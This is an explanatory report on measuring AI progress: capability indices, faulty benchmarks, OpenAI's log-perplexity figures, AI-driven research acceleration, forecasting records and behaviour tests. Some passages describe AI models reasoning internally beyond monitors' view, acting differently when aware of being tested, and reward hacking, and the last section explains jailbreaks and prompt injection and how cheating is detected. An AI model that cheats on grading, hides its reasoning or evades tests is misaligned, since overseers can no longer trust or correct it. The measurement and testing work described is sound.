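C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a_b is how sharply that benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If C_m equals D_b, the model scores 50%. Epoch AI can compare two models that never took the same test if other models took both tests, because those models' scores show how much harder one test is than the other. As old benchmarks saturate, Epoch AI can add new ones without starting a new series.

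The index's unit has no natural meaning. The Effective Altruism Forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. Modelling assumptions set the size of a point. The index can therefore rank models well but still be a poor guide to whether progress has sped up, because measuring acceleration requires comparing the sizes of successive steps.

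Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked for an acceleration in four measures. It found one in three of them, beginning around the time when developers started to use much more reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) and to let models reason at length before answering. The fourth measure, an index built from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, followed a single straight line throughout. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their recent training at such conditions. If so, the acceleration partly reflects what developers trained their models to do.

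The Effective Altruism Forum post raises a related doubt, that the index and METR's horizon may have sped up together in 2024 because of a shared flaw in measurement, since researchers write benchmarks with current models in mind. Two indicators corroborate each other only to the extent that their errors are independent, for the same reason that Dawes's equal-weight formulas gain little from counting the same fact twice.

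### Faulty benchmarks

Combining benchmarks does not fix the flaws in the individual ones. SWE-bench Verified measures whether models can fix real software bugs, using automatic tests to check their solutions. OpenAI published it in August 2024, after removing impossible tasks from an earlier version, and it became a standard measure of programming ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* withdrew the company's endorsement of the benchmark in February 2026. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and an OpenAI audit of 138 problems that models often failed found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions.

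Those 138 problems are 27.6% of the benchmark, so at least 16% of it is faulty. A model that wrote a correct fix every time might score only about 84%. To score much higher, it would have to guess or remember the particular solution the tests require. Near the top of the scale, a higher score might therefore indicate more contamination. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, and later found defects in that as well.

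FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, also had errors in 42% of its problems, which Epoch AI addressed in a corrected version in June 2026. By September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier, up from about 5% for the best model fourteen months earlier, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

The gain in mathematics is far too large for the errors to explain. But over small intervals, such errors can hide progress or make it appear where there is none. People tend to find them late because nobody looks closely at a failed problem until models have solved nearly all the others.

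### OpenAI's log-perplexity figures

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the log-perplexity of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Developers usually keep this measurement secret. Pachocki proposed it as a common measure of progress and as a basis for limits on development.

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one, across an enormous body of text. The result is a base model. Reinforcement learning and other methods then turn it into something that can follow instructions and solve problems. Log-perplexity measures the base model alone:

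L = −(1/N) × (ln p_1 + ln p_2 + … + ln p_N)

N is the number of tokens in a test text, and each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates this with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words, and the tester looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". A probability of 40% contributes −ln 0.4, or about 0.92, to the average. A lower average is better, and a perfect predictor would score 0.

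The loss, L, is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm equivalent of bits. Raising e to the power L gives perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. A model that predicts text better can also compress it more, which is why OpenAI describes a base model as a "compressor".

| | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | Ability OpenAI associates with this level |
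|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | Major advances in mathematics and cybersecurity |

Pachocki argues that these differences in log-perplexity, though they look tiny, have mattered more than anything else. In his view, pretraining creates a model's abilities, and later methods only draw them out. He also expects the measure to last, because it can be computed for weak and strong models alike. A modern benchmark would reveal little about GPT-2, and GPT-4 had largely saturated the benchmarks of GPT-2's time.

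The test text comes from OpenAI's own codebase, and OpenAI held it out of training. Because the text is private, models are less likely to have seen it than to have seen a public benchmark. The test is also narrow, since it measures only how well models predict code. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki conceded that this skill is a weak guide to the overall ability of early models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3.

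### Did pretraining speed up in 2026?

Two days after OpenAI's post, METR published an analysis of the figures, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). The paper plots 13 models by release date and fits a line with one bend. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 would have taken almost seven years at the earlier rate, but takes less than one at the later rate.

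The figure of seven is less certain than the sharp fall in log-perplexity. Fitting a bent line means estimating four numbers (a starting level, two slopes and the date of the bend) from just 13 points, and only models released since February help estimate the steeper slope. Cotra and Denain left a further, unreleased OpenAI model out of the fit.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the score hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model whose score OpenAI did not match again until around GPT-5.5. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from training done after the base model was built and from the move to reasoning models. A developer that releases several products with similar base models will produce a flat line even if its researchers are working hard on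 the next base model. Part of the bend after the flat stretch may therefore reflect when OpenAI chose to build and release bigger base models. Raschka would like to see the scores plotted against computing power, which would help to separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods.

OpenAI's explanation fits this reading. In a footnote reported by the Free Press Journal, the company attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to AI automating the work, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the held-out dataset is small.

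### Objections to log-perplexity

Log-perplexity takes no account of anything that happens after pretraining, and a great deal happens then. On 4 December Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own curve and explained why he would not rely on it. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his reply, gives the figures he used. They set OpenAI's log-perplexity scores beside a version of the Epoch index that Anthropic uses internally:

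| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The index rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while log-perplexity barely changed. GPT-4.5 had the best base model of the four but ranked third on the index. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining scores, but their index scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

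This shows that log-perplexity does not measure capability as a whole, and Pachocki does not claim that it does. Mint's *Explained* reports that he lists the omission himself and gives chain-of-thought reasoning (writing out intermediate steps) as the main example of a large gain that the measure misses. The table also partly supports him. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both answer without long reasoning, and the one with the better base model scores 10 points higher. Kaplan likewise calls the measure an excellent research tool, good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

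Base models are also worth tracking separately. IT之家 reports that Kaplan acknowledged that a model with stronger pretraining can do more of its reasoning internally, without writing it out. Developers rely on reading written reasoning to catch misbehaviour. If he is right, stronger pretraining, measured by lower log-perplexity, could weaken this important safeguard even if benchmark scores stayed the same.

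A different objection concerns the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose one tokenizer cuts a file into 1,000 tokens and a model averages 0.91 nats per token, for a total of 910 nats. A newer tokenizer cuts the same file into 900 longer tokens. A model that predicts the file equally well still has a total of 910 nats, but its average is now 1.01, so it appears much worse. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the published figures may not correct for this.

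If they do not, longer tokens would have hidden some real progress in 2024, making the early slope in METR's result too shallow and overstating the later acceleration. A hidden improvement of 0.05, for instance, would raise the earlier rate from 0.022 to roughly 0.037 a year and cut the ratio from seven to about four, but the recent fall would remain. OpenAI could resolve this by publishing the average per character of text instead, which does not depend on where tokens begin and end.

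Differences in training data cause a harder problem, since a model does best on text that resembles what it learned from. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Because the models had learned from different data, their scores on one fixed text could not be compared, so Patel and Han used ten easy benchmarks instead. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, while better methods had made it 3.7 times as efficient. At least at this small scale, most of the progress came from changes in data, which also make log-perplexity hard to compare.

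OpenAI's perplexity score would improve if the company simply trained on more code like its own. In PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief points out that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable. The scores are most useful for following one developer over time, and only if its tokenizer, test text and mix of data stay much the same.

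The most serious objection for safety is that nobody knows which abilities appear at which score, as Pachocki says. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI had given its models open mathematics problems for over a year before an upgrade to a model at about 0.76 began to answer long-standing questions one after another. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, a range OpenAI would reach within about half a year at the 2026 rate. He does not know what they will be, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them.

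Even the size of the remaining gap is unknown. Log-perplexity has a floor above zero because some of any text is unpredictable, and Mint quotes Pachocki admitting that OpenAI does not know where that floor is. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 would have removed 37% of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.5, and 48% if it were 0.6. As models approach the floor, the curve will flatten, and people may mistake this for a slowdown even though each small gain matters more than before.

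Log-perplexity is therefore good early evidence that something is about to change, but other tests are needed to establish what. It has one clear advantage over computing power, the indicator regulators have used most often. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and many with far fewer. When methods improve quickly, models can become far more capable without more training operations, and a base model's log-perplexity will at least reflect the part of that improvement due to pretraining.

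### How much of its own research does AI do?

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its own models carry out. Claude "led" less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August, under human supervision. Claude models made the ratings, so the exact shares call for caution. Anthropic had also found that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the company's rate of progress. A reader of the index alone would probably have expected a much bigger effect.

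Simple arithmetic removes most of the conflict. If AI takes over a share a of the work and does it s times as fast, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

With a = 0.26, the factor is only 1.35 even if Claude does its share instantly, because people still have to do the other 74%. AI would need to take over at least half of the work to double the pace in this way. But the index counts only the work Claude leads, and Claude also helps with the rest. If that help made people 1.5 times as fast at the remaining 74%, the overall factor would be just over 2. A share of 26% is compatible with both almost no acceleration and a doubling, depending on how much Claude's help speeds people up. The developers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged how AI assistance affected their speed.

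The finding of no doubling may already be out of date. In November 2026 METR reported on an investigation inside Anthropic, with access to unpublished information. As quoted by Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the report concludes that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The interval runs from about 1.3 to 3 times, and METR attributes a majority of the acceleration to AI, though only as probable. (RSI in the title stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

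The two findings can technically both be true, because if AI accounts for just over half of a doubling, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.5 times what it was. But Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the report shows that Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. Readers outside the company can't check this well because Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

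The estimate relies partly on the Epoch index, where a point may not mean the same at 130 as at 160. It also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz says that with public models alone, one could still argue that progress was steady apart from a single jump. Adding recent internal models raised one estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

The investigation surprised METR's team, which had not expected substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. They knew the subject as well as anyone outside the companies. Mowshowitz was not surprised, and thinks others should have believed what the companies had been telling them. The episode is therefore better evidence for measuring progress than for distrusting every informed opinion about it.

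### From capability to danger

Capability series are reasonable evidence that AI became much better at programming and mathematics during 2026, but weaker evidence of how much its progress sped up. They cover other work less well because most of the tests need answers that a computer can mark. Lee observes that real workplace tasks often depend on other people, change along the way, and end in disagreement about whether they were done properly.

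Capability measures also don't show how a model will use its abilities. Anthropic runs automated tests for misaligned behaviour (conduct its developers didn't intend), on which lower scores are better. IT之家 gives scores of 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, so misbehaviour fell as pretraining scale increased. Using capability as a direct measure of danger would have ranked the four models in the opposite order. Kaplan warns that larger models are also more aware of being tested, which might account for some of the improvement.

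Harm is further away still, since it also depends on exposure and safeguards.

Low scores support firmer conclusions than high ones. If a model cannot carry out an attack even when skilled testers try hard to make it succeed, its propensities hardly matter for that attack, and developers can use the result to argue that release is safe. This argument holds only if the testers got the model's best performance and the suite includes tasks hard enough for the model to fail. METR's measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol no longer met the second condition.

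## Forecasts about AI compared with what happened

Hundreds of people have recorded forecasts about AI since 2022, and enough of the forecast dates have passed for researchers to score the forecasts. The scores give forecasters some of the feedback that Kahneman and Klein think is necessary for sound intuition, at least on questions that are settled within a few years.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 superforecasters and experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with rewards for accurate predictions and for arguments that improved other people's predictions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope was that experts' knowledge and superforecasters' skill would lead the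 two groups to agree, but they mostly didn't. The median superforecaster's final estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the median AI expert's was 3%, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

Three years later, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had put on four AI results that then came about:

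| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A low probability for one of these results would be weak evidence of poor forecasting, because unlikely things happen. Low probabilities for all four are stronger evidence, but the results are related. Language models improved faster than people expected, which would have raised all the scores together, so the table is closer to one large surprise than to four.

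Participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their errors were smaller for AI but larger for climate technology. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

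Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters could not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suits such rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to slightly beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

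### Forecasts one year ahead

People who expected rapid progress did much better over a shorter period. At the end of 2024 the website AI Digest invited its followers to forecast the coming year, and 421 did. Most were early in their careers, half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

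| Quantity | When they forecast | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
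| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The starting values make the forecasts look slightly better than they were. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the scores to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath, and some participants knew this. Even so, predicting the FrontierMath score to within a percentage point is impressive.

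The only benchmark forecast that proved too high was for SWE-bench, and faulty questions may explain why. Epoch AI doubted that such questions had held scores down, but OpenAI's audit found enough of them that a perfect model might score only about 84%. The forecast of 88% may therefore have been impossible for any model that had not seen the answers.

The forecasters did worse on events outside the tests, where they had less past data to extrapolate from. They expected about half the revenue that the companies reached. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high", which it did. Many had argued that models would not give much practical help to people without expertise. They may still have been right about that, because the forecast was about how OpenAI would classify its own models,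 not how many novices would succeed. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with AI did no better on the main outcome than those without.

### Forecasts of biological risk

Forecasts of indicators and forecasts of harm are most directly connected in biology. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%.

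Participants then estimated the same chance under several conditions. One was that AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test in the first quarter of 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*). The test has 322 questions about what has gone wrong in a laboratory experiment and what to do next. Under that condition, the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5%.

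Most of those surveyed thought AI would not match the top team of virologists until after 2030. No model had done so at the time of the survey, but OpenAI's o3 did in April 2025, within months, so the forecast was several years out. Models had already overtaken the median virologist before the survey. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first to do so, but nobody knew that models had been ahead for a year until SecureBio built and ran the test. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test.

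It is tempting to conclude that the experts' estimate of the risk is now 1.5%. The rules of probability do put some pressure on anyone who gave both median answers:

P(epidemic) ≥ P(condition) × P(epidemic, given the condition)

Someone whose overall estimate was 0.3%, and whose estimate if the condition were met was 1.5%, could have put at most a 20% chance on the condition. Once it was met, they should have raised their overall estimate substantially, unless they had learned something reassuring in the meantime.

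The next people the institute asked showed no sign of having done so. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after August 2025, when o3 had already passed the test. Their median estimate of the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, although the definition was now slightly wider, including outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The comparison is loose because these were different people, but it suggests that experts are poor at predicting what they will believe once an indicator reaches a given level. An early pass may also persuade people that the test was easier than they had thought, rather than that the danger is greater.

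The same 77 people had forecast the results of the laboratory trial before they were in. Virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast that 40% of the novices with AI would complete the core tasks. Superforecasters expected 16%, and the true figure was 5.2%. The groups were small, and the differences between them are not statistically significant. Superforecasters, who had been the furthest off about AI's test scores in 2022, were the closest about its practical help in 2025, and a habit of expecting little change would produce both results.

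Parry and colleagues surveyed 65 of the participants again after showing them the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The median was 0.7% when participants were asked to imagine a later trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. Participants treated such trials as evidence, but their adjustments were small compared with their disagreement in the first survey, where the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

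### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, every month. In late 2025 it asked the panel to predict the best score any model would achieve on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached the 33% forecast for 2030 within weeks of the survey closing.

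The gap between the forecast and the result looks less dramatic in problems than in percentages. A reader of the report pointed out that the hard section held only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The median forecast for 2026 amounted to about two. The leading models at the time of the survey had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. The experts were too cautious, but the benchmark is too small to show by how much.

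In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public to forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours, and the public 3 hours (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of 3.1 hours.

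These forecasts imply a doubling time of about 216 days (from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the 255 days to the end of December), which is close to the seven months that METR first published in March 2025. METR's January 2026 update had put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days for the 50% horizon, a rate that would have taken the panel's figure to about 11 hours. The experts seem to have predicted that progress would return to its old pace. It may be hard to determine whether they were right, because METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol in June varied 24-fold depending on how cheating was treated.

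Researchers can also dispute an outcome after it seems to have happened. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* claimed that AI had caught up with the best human forecasters on the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts come from a single exercise in 2024, so the comparison is between current models and people's performance two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and has an obvious interest, but the objection is sound. If AI systems do forecast as well as skilled people, informed judgement will become cheap enough to repeat every day.

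### Extending a trend

Since simple rules held their own in the 2022 tournament, one might prefer to extend a line and leave experts out of it. METR's horizon offers a clean test. If the horizon doubles every d days, then after t days it is

H = H_0 × 2^(t/d)

Take Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025 as H_0. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later. The prediction for it depends on d, and d depends on which years of data one fits:

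| Data behind the trend | Doubling time | Predicted horizon, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.2 hours |
| 2019 to January 2026 | 196 days | 3.4 hours |
| 2023 to January 2026 | 131 days | 6.2 hours |
| 2024 to January 2026 | 89 days | 14.8 hours |

METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Extending the long-term trend, the obvious choice in early 2025, gave a forecast that was too low by a factor of nearly four and fell below even the bottom of that interval.

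The last row comes closest, but it was hardly a prediction, because METR calculated the 89-day figure in January 2026 from data that included the 2025 models and so already covered most of the period being predicted. A fair test would use readings from later in 2026, but by then METR could no longer measure the strongest models reliably.

METR also changed how it measures models between the forecast and the outcome. A new set of tasks in January 2026 raised its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 from 289 minutes to 320, and a correction in March lowered recent estimates by up to 20%. These changes are too small to explain why the forecast was off by a factor of four.

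The formula does not determine which row to use. A long window includes more models and has less noise, but a short one makes sense if developers began to train models in a new way, as they did when reasoning models appeared in 2024, because the older points then describe a process that no longer exists. Someone has to choose the window, and the answer ranges from about 3 hours to about 15 depending on that choice. Dawes found that formulas beat experts once experts had chosen the right facts to put into them, but here choosing the facts is most of the problem.

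### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Some well-known forecasts instead predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) supports the scenario partly by extending METR's trend until an AI can do any programming task that a leading company's best engineer can do, but faster and more cheaply. The forecasters' own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), put progress on the measurable predictions at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a year of progress in the scenario takes about 18 months.

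Their dates have since moved later and then earlier. Within weeks of publication, one author, Eli Lifland, revised the model in response to criticism, and his forecasts became somewhat later. After Claude Opus 4.6 came out, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers, as reported in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). He and Lifland cited new models and METR's new scale among their reasons. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made the dates slightly earlier again.

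After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that he had cut his probability of full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. By late 2026, METR's findings at Anthropic had shown faster progress than he expected. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the predicted dates for general AI also moved a couple of years later during 2025. That change was small compared with the earlier shift, which Sarma and colleagues describe as a move from 50 years away to five.

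So far, only the predictions that have been checked against outcomes count as errors. Forecasters who move a predicted date later have changed their minds, and their earlier date may still have been right. But forecasts that swing with each major release contain little information beyond the latest indicator.

### Why accurate forecasters may still be wrong about catastrophe

The organisers of the 2022 tournament hoped that accuracy on short-run questions would show whose long-run estimates to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and their estimates of catastrophic risk. The most accurate quarter of participants were not reliably more or less worried than the rest. With 38 questions, few of them about AI, the tournament could easily have missed a modest relationship. Even a longer record might not show whose long-run estimates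 to trust.

A few years without a catastrophe provide very little evidence about whose forecasts of AI risk are right. A Forecasting Research Institute project brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. If each figure is spread evenly over the 77 years from 2023, the chance of four years without a catastrophe would be 98.8% on the concerned group's forecast and 99.99% on the sceptics'. Four such years therefore favour the sceptics by a ratio of about 1.01 to 1, which is almost no evidence. People who expect the danger to come later in the century would treat those years as even weaker evidence.

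Scoring rules also barely penalize errors about rare events. The common Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. If the true chance is q and a forecaster says p, the error adds (p − q)² to the expected score. Saying 60% when the true chance is 50% adds 0.01. Saying 1% when the true chance is 0.01% adds only about 0.0001, so a forecaster could overstate every remote danger a hundredfold and still have an excellent record.

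The main difficulty is inferring harm from an indicator, because a forecaster can predict benchmark scores correctly and still be wrong about what follows from them. Epoch AI cites two forecasters, Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who disagree by decades about when transformative AI will arrive. Much of their disagreement is about what benchmarks mean, not how fast scores will rise. In the survey for 2025, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about as well as people who expected them later.

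Wording affects the answers too. In the largest survey of the field, run by the research group AI Impacts, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of every occupation, which sounds much the same. Respondents who were asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment gave a median of 5%. Others were asked for the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI, and their median was 10%. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely.

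Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Many researchers seem to take the possibility seriously, but few seem to have a stable number in mind. Journalists often quote such figures as what AI researchers believe, which makes those beliefs sound more settled than they seem to be.

Survey designers can also add confusion. The Effective Altruism Forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* criticises a question that asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would eventually choose each of several scenarios for 2030. The institute reported the answers as probabilities, but a panellist would write down 30% whether they were 51% or 99% sure that 30% of the panel would choose a scenario.

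### Should governments use these probabilities?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. A probability can come from the frequency of similar past events, as an insurer's does, or from a tested theory, as with the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth. Extinction caused by AI has neither, so estimates of its probability rest on personal judgement that nobody can check. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that restricts companies or citizens owes them a justification they can examine, and that an expert's hunch is not one, however precise the number. They prefer policies that would be worth having whatever the probability is.

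Much of this seems right, and the surveys support it. The usual reply is that a government still has to judge the probability of a catastrophe, even if it never writes down a number. Suppose a measure would remove a tenth of the risk. If avoiding a catastrophe is worth 10,000 times what the measure costs, the measure is worthwhile at any probability above 0.1%, so both the sceptics, at 0.12%, and the concerned group, at 20%, should support it. If avoiding a catastrophe is worth only 100 times the cost, the probability has to exceed 10%, so only the concerned group should. Cheap precautions are therefore worthwhile at almost any estimate, but the case for expensive ones depends on a probability that nobody can verify, and a government that rejects them is guessing at it as much as one that adopts them.

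Sarma and colleagues would instead use AI forecasts to describe situations that a government should be ready for. Military planners similarly prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible and the consequences would be severe. This approach avoids false precision, but a government with a limited budget would still need another way to decide how much to spend on preparing for each situation.

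The 22 participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's project spent weeks looking for questions, with answers due by 2030, that would change their minds about the probability of an AI catastrophe. The two sides were roughly 20 percentage points apart, and neither moved much towards the other. They expected the answer to one of the best questions they found to narrow the gap by about one percentage point.

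## Tests of model behaviour as evidence of safety progress

Behaviour tests do not take years to produce results. A tester gives a model a request or a task, records what it does, and repeats the test on the next model. These tests cover propensities and safeguards, which capability tests leave out. Newer models do much better than older ones on many behaviour tests, but it is unclear how much of the improvement carries over to real use.

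### What the tests score

The simplest score is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Testers send the model a list of requests, such as one for help with a weapon, and a person or another AI model marks whether each answer is a refusal.

Real attackers disguise what they want, so other tests measure how well a model resists manipulation. In a jailbreak, the user rewords a forbidden request until the model complies. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read while working for someone else, such as a web page. Testers usually report the share of attacks that succeed, which understates the chance that an attacker who keeps trying will succeed. In Gray Swan's public contest in November 2026, participants broke the safeguards of GPT-6.1 Terra in 0.3% of attempts and those of Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 11.4%. If each attempt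 independently had the same chance of success, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once after about 230 attempts on the first model and six on the second.

Reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how a task is graded, is harder to count because testers have to notice it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes two methods of detecting it. On AI research tasks with open-ended scores, METR looked for runs with suspiciously high scores. It then read every run in the three groups of tasks where it had found cheating, and found far more cases, because many attempts to cheat had failed and so had not raised the score. On tasks with capped scores, METR had another AI model search the transcripts. Both methods flagged many runs in which the model had not cheated. A published rate therefore depends on how thoroughly the testers looked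 as well as on how often the model cheated.

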